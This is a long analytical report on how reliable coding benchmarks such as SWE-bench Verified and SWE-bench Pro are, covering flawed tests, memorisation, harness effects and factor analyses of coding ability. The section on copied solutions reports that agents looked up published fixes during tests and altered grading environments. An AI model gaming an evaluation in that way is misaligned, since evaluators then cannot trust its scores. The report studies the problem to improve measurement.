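OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user asked for the diagrams drawn by pylint's companion tool to show each value's type. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. If a model solves the problem without creating a function called `get_annotation`, the import fails before the tests can check the model's code.

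Other tests check for work that the description leaves out. In a task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, one pull request dealt with three reports about the same function. The task description includes only one of them, which says the function misses a root of an equation. The tests cover all three, so models often fixed that bug and still failed.

OpenAI found these examples in an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced particular details of the code. In 18.8%, they checked for unstated functionality, and 5.1% had other serious flaws.

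These figures add up to 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks, which is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, some ordinary solutions evidently pass their tests, but wrong ones may pass too.

### Why estimates of the error rate differ

In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were invalid. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions on the leaderboard had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two of the five had solved gives 10%.

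The two teams looked for faults in different sets of tasks. The 6% estimate assumes that 35% of the hardest 17% of the benchmark is faulty, while OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of a larger set, 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI's set would include a task that o3 passed in 20 of 64 runs, whereas Brand and Denain's list of unsolved tasks excluded any task that one of the five submissions passed, even by luck. OpenAI also had more people check each task, so they were more likely to notice a fault.

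Leniency is a less likely explanation, because Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict. For example, they counted a task as invalid because its issue describes a problem with negative hours, but its tests also check negative minutes. Epoch AI still gives the 5% to 10% estimate on its benchmark page, next to the label "Flawed". OpenAI's 16% is the better estimate of how many tasks have serious faults, because it comes from a larger and more thorough review.

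A broader definition gives a higher figure. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) counted tests as too strict if they would reject at least one reasonable correct fix. They flagged a task only if two language models, given its description and tests, both classified the tests as too strict. This method flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of the public tasks in Pro. When checked on tasks that people had already judged, it flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without a known problem.

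One flagged task is to fix a Django date field that crashes when someone enters a very large year. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", but the issue doesn't specify a return value. A model can still pass such a task by choosing the required behavior. The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the other tasks. The flagged 23% of tasks are therefore those on which a good answer might fail, though many of them can be passed.

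Strict tests lower scores, and Aggarwal and Hu tried to measure by how much. They had a language model loosen the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original ones, and 61% passed. Because loosening a sound test also lets more code pass, they did the same for tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed there.

If every patch that newly passes the loosened tests on a flagged task is correct, each of the top 30 submissions would be credited with 33 to 60 more solved tasks, raising its score by 6.6 to 12 percentage points. Of the 30, 28 would change rank, by up to ten places. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper bound, because some patches may be wrong in the part that the loosened tests no longer check.

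### Wrong fixes that pass

Weak tests raise scores. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something that other tests in the project would have caught. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the projects' own tests on patches from three coding systems, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed these tests.

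The researchers also had a language model write tests to find differences between the systems' patches and the human fixes. It found differences in 29.6% of the passing patches. Because a patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct, they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that these patches had raised the systems' scores by roughly 6 percentage points.

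In one case, when a particular setting was on, SymPy wrongly treated a point's coordinates as imaginary numbers and raised an error instead of creating the point. One system's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever that setting was on. The error went away and the tests passed, but SymPy would now accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect by having language models write plausible but wrong fixes, then tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 systems. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

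Some of those rejections are debatable. One Django task is to change how the program passes a database password to another program. The strengthened test uses a password stored as a number, and 25 patches fail because they do not convert it to text. A maintainer might want that conversion, but the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords, so the test could be considered too strict.

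Whether a test is too strict or too weak depends on how much a programmer should infer from a short description. Yu and colleagues tried to limit the problem by loosening tests that were tied to the human fix. They also had three language models vote on whether a different fix was equivalent. Even so, their 19.8% is less certain than the 7.8% from tests written by the projects' developers.

Problems with the human fix can also affect scores. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, compared all 500 issues in Verified with their fixes and found a mismatch in 68 tasks, or 13.6%. Most often, the fix was incomplete or introduced a bug that someone had to repair later. Tests based on such a fix may accept a partial solution or require the faulty behaviour, so they can raise or lower a score.

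Removing the 68 tasks raised pass rates by an average of 2.77 points and changed the rank of 84 of 131 systems. But most moved only one or two places, and removing 68 tasks at random would also reorder nearly tied systems.

Strict and weak tests partly offset each other in an average score, but the net effect can differ between models. A model that tends to choose the expected names but overlooks unusual inputs will lose few points to strict tests and gain some from weak ones. A more careful model that chooses different names will lose more to strict tests and gain less from weak ones.

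### How a model can score 80.3% when 30% of tasks are broken

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the public set.

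OpenAI summarises the two results as a fault rate of about 30%. The other 445 tasks did not get the same scrutiny, so they may contain further faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for a single space but whose hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but no model could score above 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible.

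This happens because models can pass many of the broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so even a model that solved all of those must have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken ones. Some of these were probably easier than intended, since the engineers named weak tests as the main problem in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark). Even if the model passed all 69, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions.

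A model can pass a task with an overly strict test by making the same choices as the original programmer. The surrounding code may suggest those choices, since projects tend to name things consistently. The model may also have seen the original solution.

If the 82 faulty tasks in Verified were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, wrote on Hacker News that the top score was 93.9%. A model with that score must have passed at least 50 of the 82 tasks, even if it solved every other task. This makes the score hard to interpret, though it does not prove that the model cheated or that OpenAI's audit was wrong.

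### Scale AI's repaired benchmark

The data company Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI released a revised version of SWE-bench Pro in October 2026. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they discarded 89 of the 731 tasks and repaired 391, leaving 642.

They therefore repaired or removed 66% of the tasks, but this figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to the files that run the grading. Many of these changes restrict a run to the relevant tests, because running a project's whole test suite could run out of memory or time. In another 141 tasks, as in OpenAI's pylint example, the tests require something that the instructions do not state.

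One of these tasks concerns a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When the program cannot read an application's name, it must report "Sample" to pass the hidden test, but the instructions led models to make it report "Sample.app". No system solved the task in its original form. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems they tested solved it.

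The engineers preferred to correct the instructions rather than the tests. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then wrote code from the corrected instructions, and they kept the correction only if that code passed the hidden tests. This is a good check that a person can solve the task from the instructions. The work, including the review of suspected faults, took 23 engineers 404 hours.

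On the repaired tasks, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4%, and the lowest-scoring of the eleven systems in the main comparison solves 87.2%. Every task has been solved by at least one leading model, so faults in the tasks probably caused many of the failures on the old version.

The repairs also made many of the instructions more detailed, so a score of 99.4% says little about how a model handles vague ones.

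Writing tasks from scratch, as DeepSWE's makers did, does not necessarily make the instructions complete. *TestJack* (2026) classed the instructions as underspecified in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. It treats a requirement as ambiguous if the instructions omit it and most models that pass the task ignore it. The official tests evidently don't enforce such requirements, so the omissions affect scores less than the count might suggest.

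### What models remember

Contamination tends to raise scores. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to it because its tasks are years old and come from public projects that models often train on.

OpenAI tested for this in its February audit. It used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized details of each task, over as many as 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Claude quoted a comment from the code that one fix had removed. Given only the identifier of the Django username task described earlier, Gemini produced the corrected search pattern and the line numbers of the change.

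This is strong evidence that the models had seen these particular fixes. It does not show how many of the 500 tasks they remember, or how often memory helps them in an ordinary test, where no one prompts them to recall the fix. Memory would hardly matter in the username task, since the bug report contains the corrected pattern.

Another Django task is a better example of memory affecting a score. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which is not explicitly requested in the description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django might have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model had information about the project's later history that a programmer working from the description would have had to guess. This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had considered them almost impossible.

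Contamination makes strict tests a bigger problem. If a test requires a specific name, a model that remembers the name passes, even if its code is no better than that of a model that fails. OpenAI reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but does not say how many points this adds to a score.

### Guessing the right file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, looked for signs of memorization in ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They gave each model a project's name and the text of an issue, without the project's code or a list of its files, and asked which file needed to change.

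| Source of the issues | Share of files named correctly |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60% to 76% |
| Other tasks in the full SWE-bench | 57% to 71% |
| Newer issues from three of the same projects | 50% to 68% |
| Issues from two projects outside SWE-bench | at most 53% |

Liang and colleagues attribute these results to two kinds of memory. They think models score lower on newer issues than on Verified because the models remember specific SWE-bench tasks, which were collected before the newer issues appeared. They attribute the larger drop on outside projects to the models' unusual familiarity with the projects in SWE-bench.

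Both comparisons have other possible explanations. OpenAI's reviewers selected the tasks in Verified partly for their clear descriptions, and a clear description makes it easier to guess the file. The outside issues were the earliest available ones from the Python libraries pandas and PyTorch. If those projects have since moved their files, a model that knows the current layout would give the wrong answer.

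Liang and colleagues ruled out file names in the issue text as the explanation for models' higher scores on Verified. The issue text mentions the right file in 27.0% of the Verified tasks and 16.5% of the outside ones, but when they left out issues that name files, models still did best on Verified and much worse on outside projects.

In a second test, they deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in the models' code also appeared in the human version. The highest share was 35.0% on Verified, 18.3% on newer tasks from the same projects, and about 18% elsewhere. Familiarity with the projects does not easily explain this difference, so this result is better evidence that models remember specific fixes. It is not conclusive, because any two correct versions of a function will share some text, especially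 if the function is short and simple.

A little evidence points the other way. Brand and Denain note that SWE-bench Multimodal found that a model did *better* on issues from after its training data ended. They add that there were few such issues and they may have been easier.

Knowing a project well is also a legitimate advantage. An experienced Django developer could often name the faulty file from a bug report. If the score is meant to show how well a model fixes bugs in popular Python libraries, familiarity with them is part of the skill. That familiarity becomes a problem when someone uses the score to predict how the model will do on a company's private code, which it has never seen.

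Memorization could change how models rank if some had seen more of the solutions than others. But all ten models in the file-guessing test did best on Verified, which suggests that memorization raises most scores somewhat, not just those of one company's models.

### Solutions copied during a test

An agent with internet access may be able to find the original fix while working on a task. While repairing SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost passes equal almost 16% of the benchmark, far more than the gap between most leading models.

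Some agents also altered the grading environment. The revised benchmark blocks internet access while an agent works and grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project. These measures cannot prevent a model from using what it learned in training, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public solutions predate the models they tested.

Copying solutions can change how models rank, because some models copy more than others and some test environments make copying easier. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. When DeepSWE replaced it, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. DeepSWE also contains different tasks, so copying may not account for the whole change.

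### The same model in a different harness

Harnesses differ in the tools they give a model. SWE-agent shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and checks its edits for errors, while other harnesses have the model make several attempts and choose one. A model that can work out the right fix for a bug may still fail if it is bad at using the harness's tools.

Brand and Denain collected scores on Verified for the same models in different harnesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% in one harness and 70.2% in a custom one. GPT-4o scored 23% in SWE-agent and 33.2% in Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed series of steps. For DeepSeek's R1, Epoch AI measured 33% with its own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. The tools may explain much of this gap, because Epoch AI found some models often failed to use its tools correctly. But different organisations ran the two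 tests, so other settings may have differed too.

Harnesses also mattered for later models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching harnesses made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI also reports on its benchmark page that scores improved significantly after it upgraded its harness and raised its token limits in February 2026. Someone comparing one model's January score with another's March score could mistake the effect of these changes for a better model. Epoch AI avoids this by leaving the older results out of its default chart.

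Brand and Denain conclude that the harness matters as much as the model. Their figures support this only for models that are fairly close. GPT-4o in its better harness scored 29 points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its worse harness.

In a more controlled comparison, Dan and colleagues tested three open models in three harnesses on the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, keeping the tasks and time limit the same.

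| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The harness made little difference to the first two models, but Inkling scored 7.5 points higher in OpenCode than in Pi. The models' ranking can also change with the harness. Kimi K3 is ahead of GLM-5.3 in two of the harnesses and 0.6 points behind in Pi, although a gap that small could easily be chance.

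When a model solves 96% of the tasks in one harness, a better harness can add at most four points, so these results do not show that harnesses have stopped mattering for strong models. The choice of harness can still affect token use. Kimi K3 scored nearly the same in Pi and mini-SWE-agent, but used about 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

Smaller technical details can also affect scores. In 13 attempts, the grading crashed because Pi or OpenCode had supplied a different version of a program than the grader used, and these attempts counted as failures. Companies have also left out tasks that did not run reliably on their computers. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks in Verified for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI leaves out 16. It calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points, though in practice the change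 is far smaller.

The harness cannot simply be subtracted from a score, because its effect depends on the model. Pi costs Inkling several points but GLM-5.3 none.

Evaluators can run every model in the same harness, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It also documents its hardware, because that can affect results too. A common harness makes the comparison more controlled, but it may favour models whose developers trained them with similar tools. Evaluators can instead run each model in its own company's harness. This shows what that company's customers would get, but the score then reflects the quality of both the model and the product.

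Whether to hold the harness constant depends on what someone wants to know. A researcher comparing models should try to use the same harness for all of them, because differences between harnesses are construct-irrelevant variance in that comparison. But a firm choosing between Claude Code and Codex is buying the harness as well as the model.

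## Whether one general coding ability lies behind the scores

Calling a score "coding ability" assumes that performance on different programming tasks shares a common factor, so that a model's score also reflects how well it does on tasks the benchmark leaves out. Psychologists make a similar assumption when they infer general intelligence from different tests, and they have a standard way to express it formally.

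### The common-factor model

In its simplest form, the model is

score = loading × general ability + task-specific skill + error

General ability is a single number for each AI model. Each task has a loading, which is the number of points a model's score on that task rises when its general ability rises by one. Task-specific skill is anything else that helps a model with one kind of task but not with others, such as knowing how to use a particular harness. Error is the effect of chance, such as a lucky guess. If all the loadings are positive, models with more general ability tend to score higher on every task, so scores on different tasks correlate.

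The table shows scores, ignoring error, for a hypothetical model that starts with a general ability of 50 and a specific skill at issue resolution of 5. It gives the scores before training, after training that raises only the specific skill to 30, and after different training that raises only the general ability to 60.

| Task | Loading | Specific skill | Score before | After narrow training | After general training |
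|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue resolution | 0.6 | 5 | 35 | 60 | 41 |
| Program repair | 0.8 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 53 |
| Code completion | 0.9 | 10 | 55 | 55 | 64 |

The narrow training adds 25 points to the issue-resolution score, compared with 6 for the general training, but it leaves the model no better at the other two tasks. Someone who sees only the issue-resolution scores would prefer the narrow training and miss this limitation.

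### Seven models trained to resolve issues

Shibaev and colleagues ran this kind of check on seven publicly available models. Other teams had made these by further training existing Qwen models on records of agents resolving issues, and reported that this training raised the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 13 to 33 percentage points.

The new tests used Django, the source of nearly half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the training had improved a general ability to work on codebases, the improvement should show up on other tasks in the same code. The researchers chose 359 methods (functions that belong to a class) from Django 4.0.4 and built three tasks around each one:

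- In generation, the model sees a file with the body of one method removed, along with a description of what the method should do, and writes the body.
- In completion, the model sees the file only up to about halfway through the method and writes the rest, without a description.
- In repair, the model sees a file with one broken method and the error report from Django's tests, and has to find and correct the method.

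The researchers chose tests for each method by replacing its body with a line that returns nothing and recording which of Django's own tests then failed. An answer had to pass all of those tests. They also gave the models 341 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench to see whether the training helped with tasks less similar to it.

The table shows how each model's scores differ, in percentage points, from those of the model it was made from. (DeepSWE-Preview is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark.)

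| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
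| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Outside SWE-bench, scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons and rose in the other 10. Skywork-SWE's score rose from 7.0% to 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 47.4% to 41.8% on repair, which sounds like the task most similar to SWE-bench. Its scores also fell slightly on completion and contest problems, but rose from 64.1% to 68.8% on generation.

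The count of 18 to 10 makes the training look more harmful than it probably was. OpenHands LM 32B and SWE-agent-LM-7B sometimes failed to present their answers as instructed. Without these two models, scores fell in 11 comparisons and rose in 9, which looks more like a lack of transfer than general damage.

All five of these models improved at generation, but four got worse at completion and four at repair. Training on issues may help a little with writing a method from a description. With 359 tasks, though, a single score near 65% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so none of these gains is convincing by itself. Three of the five models also share the same starting model, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Even if the gains are real, they are at most 4.7 points, compared with 17 to 33 on SWE-bench.

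### What the models had learned

Some of the lost points had little to do with programming. Shibaev and colleagues tracked every answer on the Django tasks and found that the share of correct answers fell from 52.4% to 43.1%. Formatting was the cause in 47.2% of the cases where an answer got worse. SWE-agent-LM-7B, for example, often wrapped its code in the markup that an agent uses, and the grading program couldn't run it. The other 52.8% involved real mistakes, such as code that ran but failed the tests.

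A second check suggests that the training mainly improved the model's ability to work inside an agent harness. The researchers gave some models the generation task in SWE-agent, a harness in which the model has to open and edit the file itself. With a limit of ten steps, the larger Qwen2.5-Coder model solved 8.6% of the tasks in the harness, compared with 64.1% when simply asked for the code. SWE-agent-LM-32B, which is the same model after training on issues, solved 39.6% in the harness with the same limit. When simply asked for the code, it solved 66.6%, barely more than the original.

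So the training made the model much better at working in the harness but barely improved the code it wrote when asked directly. Better use of the harness may also explain part of its rise from 7.0% to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, since the original model may have known how to fix some of the bugs but been unable to complete the steps needed in the harness. Using a harness well is valuable in a coding agent, but in the common-factor model it counts as a specific skill.

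The step limit mattered too. With 75 steps instead of ten, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5%, still slightly below its score without a harness.

### Training on one Django task at a time

Shibaev and colleagues also trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They made three versions of each, one for each Django task. The training examples came from 3,180 other methods in the same codebase. To keep the test fair, the researchers never put related classes in both the training and test data.

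Each of the six versions improved on the task it was trained on, by 5.3 to 23.1 points. On the other two Django tasks and LiveCodeBench, 13 scores fell and 5 rose. Training the larger model on completion raised its completion score from 60.2% to 74.7% but cut its repair score from 47.4% to 24.5%. The smaller model's generation score fell from 52.9% to 19.8% after the same training, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the output format.

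These results show that a model can improve a lot at one task without improving at closely related ones, but not that this is unavoidable. The researchers used one reasonable training recipe and did not search for the best one, and training on a mixture of tasks might have worked better.

Even before any extra training, the ranking of two Qwen models depended on the task. Qwen3-32B scored higher than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench Verified (23.0% to 7.0%) and LiveCodeBench (61.0% to 28.2%), but lower on completion (43.5% to 60.2%), where the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder also beat it with 51.0%. On generation and repair, the two larger models were within about three points of each other. Shibaev and colleagues call the change in ranking "suggestive rather than definitive" because it concerns only one pair of models.

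The experiments have other limits. The models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and the researchers ran each test only once. Most of the tests used no harness, although people use coding agents with one. Half of the test methods are four lines or shorter, and they come from public code that the models may have seen in training. The strongest conclusion is about narrow further training of the kind academic papers often report. Companies train their leading models on a much wider range of material, so the results may not apply to those models.

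### Signs of a common factor

Some evidence for a common factor comes from Shibaev and colleagues, who ran eight commercial models on the Django tasks, mainly to check that the tasks were solvable. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by 8 points on generation, 13 on completion and 18 on repair. Across the eight models, scores on generation and completion correlate at about 0.6, generation and repair at about 0.5, and completion and repair at about 0.4. A common factor would produce positive correlations like these, but eight models are too few to estimate them precisely.

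Despite the correlations, models can also differ in ways that matter to a user. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored within two points of each other on generation and completion, but on repair GPT-5 scored 79.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 61.0%.

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combined a much larger collection of results, with 923,158 records from 30 benchmarks for AI agents, and sorted the benchmarks into five groups. For each task, it tracked the best result that any available model had achieved. Between 2024 and 2026, this measure rose in all five groups, most of all in programming, where it rose by 0.63, to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the best results on different tasks could come from different models, so the rise does not show that any one model improved at everything.

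Krsteski and colleagues also estimated a single ability for each model with the Rasch model, which psychologists use for exams. It gives each AI model *m* an ability *θ*ₘ and each task *t* a difficulty *β*ₜ, and predicts that the model will succeed with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*β*ₜ − *θ*ₘ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. A ranking of 56 models by this ability on programming tasks had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking in Epoch AI's separately calculated coding index. The two rankings may rest partly on the same benchmarks, which would raise the correlation.

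Ability also seems to carry over between harnesses, at least on one benchmark. *Model or Scaffold* (2026) analysed 62,682 attempts at the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The choice of model accounted for 88% of the variation in ability, the harness for 8%, and particular pairings of the two for 4%. For 25 models, ability estimates based on one common harness correlated at .95 with estimates based on the others. This makes it less likely that the differences between these models come mainly from familiarity with one harness. These results don't show that the same models would lead on a different kind of task.

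*Before They Can Solve* (2026) compared ten models' ranks on Terminal-Bench with their ranks on SWE-bench Verified. The ranks broadly agreed, and two models accounted for most of the disagreement. Kimi K2 ranked fourth on SWE-bench Verified but eighth on Terminal-Bench, while Gemma 4 26B ranked ninth on SWE-bench Verified and sixth on Terminal-Bench. A common factor can explain the broad agreement, but someone who chose Kimi K2 for terminal work because of its SWE-bench Verified rank would have overestimated it.

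### A general factor, but perhaps not a coding factor

Several studies have looked for a common factor across different kinds of benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. Across 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, this sum captured 90% of the variation. In tests of human intelligence, the figure is typically 40% to 60%.

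Other samples give lower but still high figures. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, although a statistical test supports keeping up to three factors.

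These results are often better evidence for general ability than for coding ability. HumanEval is the only coding benchmark among Krakauer's five, and its weight in the sum is 0.45, while all five weights lie between 0.44 and 0.46. HumanEval therefore behaves much like a test of general knowledge or school mathematics. Discriminant evidence for a distinct coding ability would require several coding tests alongside tests of other subjects. The strong correlations within LiveCodeBench don't provide this evidence, because all four of its task types involve code.

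Correlations should also be high simply because models have improved over time. Early models were bad at everything and later ones are good at most things, so a sample covering several years will show a strong common factor even if models released in the same month have quite different strengths. Krakauer looked at shorter periods using four of the benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a trend. Many models were also scoring near the top of HumanEval by then, which leaves little variation to correlate with other scores.

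A strong factor might also be only a summary of the scores, with no single ability behind it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests could correlate because each draws on many small abilities and the sets overlap. In coding, these abilities might include reading error messages, knowing Python's libraries and keeping track of variables. Krakauer adds that language models train on much of the same text, which could also produce correlations. On Thomson's account, training on one task helps with another only as far as the two draw on the same small abilities, so it could produce large gains on some tasks and none on others.

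### Does the general factor just measure size?

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the apparent general factor is largely a proxy for model size. Larger models do better on most tests, so if a statistical method doesn't account for size, its effect may look like an ability.

Kearns used the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, tracking objects as people swap them, and working out dates. The study can show how to look for a common factor, but it can't show whether one lies behind coding scores because none of the sets is a coding benchmark.

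The usual method extends the common-factor equation to several factors by treating each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved abilities plus an error. The weights are those that best reproduce the correlations in the data. When Kearns fitted this equation with five factors, one of them explained 72% of the variance that the tasks share, and scores on that factor rose with model size.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes each model's number of parameters as an influence on every ability. It also replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, because multiple-choice scores cannot rise above 100% and guessing earns some points. With both changes, three factors replace the single dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first is strongest on tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as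 spotting sarcasm, and the third on tasks that require tracking several steps. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was an illusion.

The results do not fully support that explanation. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve but left out model size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split. The curve, rather than the information about size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size does explain part of the agreement between tasks, but the average correlation was still substantial after Kearns allowed for it, falling from 0.64 to 0.48. The new model predicted scores on unseen tasks with a smaller average error than a method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

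In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion from the same leaderboard. They used six benchmarks, again with no coding benchmark among them, and compared six possible structures, including one with a single factor and one with unrelated factors. They preferred a structure in which each answer depends on a general factor and a separate factor for its benchmark, much like the equation at the start of this section. They describe the general factor as strong and stable, and find that it rises with model size.

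The two studies agree that model size matters but disagree about what follows. An effect of size doesn't rule out a general ability, because size can be its cause. If larger models are better at a wide range of tasks, a buyer can reasonably call that a general ability, whatever produced it. A researcher testing whether a new training method improved a model has more reason to remove the effect of size.

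Hardy and colleagues also show that a general factor may provide little information about the very best models. When they ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average, about 90% of the models in the top 1% stayed in the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%.

None of these studies directly tests for a coding factor. A direct test would need a large set of models, several kinds of programming task and several tests of other subjects, preferably all run with the same harness. Researchers could then check whether the coding scores still correlate after controlling for general ability. Berndt and colleagues plan to study the factor structure of agents' coding abilities, and say that this kind of evidence would support broader interpretations of the scores.

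### How much coding tasks differ

Whether scores on one benchmark carry over to another also depends on how similar their tasks are. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) compared 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks, two made up mainly of bug fixes and three mainly of new features. They described each task by its gold patch (the reference solution), using three axes.

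Spread describes how widely a change is distributed over the codebase. One measure of it is the share of the project's folders that the change reaches. Another is how evenly the changed lines fall across *n* files, calculated as

*H* = −(1 / log₂ *n*) × Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of changed lines in file *k*. A change with 50 lines in each of two files scores 1, while one with 90 lines in one file and 10 in the other scores about 0.47. A change to a single file scores 0 by definition.

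Novelty is the number of added lines divided by the total number of added and deleted lines. Adding 30 lines and deleting 10 gives 0.75. Because novelty depends only on these line counts, copying in an old function would count as highly novel.

Centrality describes the code that the change affects. It combines how much other code depends on the affected code, how much the affected code depends on other code, how often recent changes touched the same files, and how large and complex the affected functions are. A change to a component that many others use would score higher than the same change to a rarely used script.

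Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two axes. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, although both consist mainly of bug fixes. Some of the differences come from how the benchmarks were built. FeatBench accepts only changes to existing functions. In FeatureBench, the agent must restore the functionality of at least 100 lines deleted from a working program, so nearly all of the reference changes are added code. The threshold for counting two benchmarks as different was fairly low, at 0.2 standard deviations, so some of the differences may be small in practice.

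Shayanfar and colleagues then ran three Claude models in Claude Code and three Qwen models in Qwen Code on every task, 14,922 runs in total. For all six models, resolved tasks tended to have lower Spread and Centrality than unresolved ones. The associations were modest, at 0.14 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Failures were more common in the middle of the Novelty range, where a change both adds and removes code.

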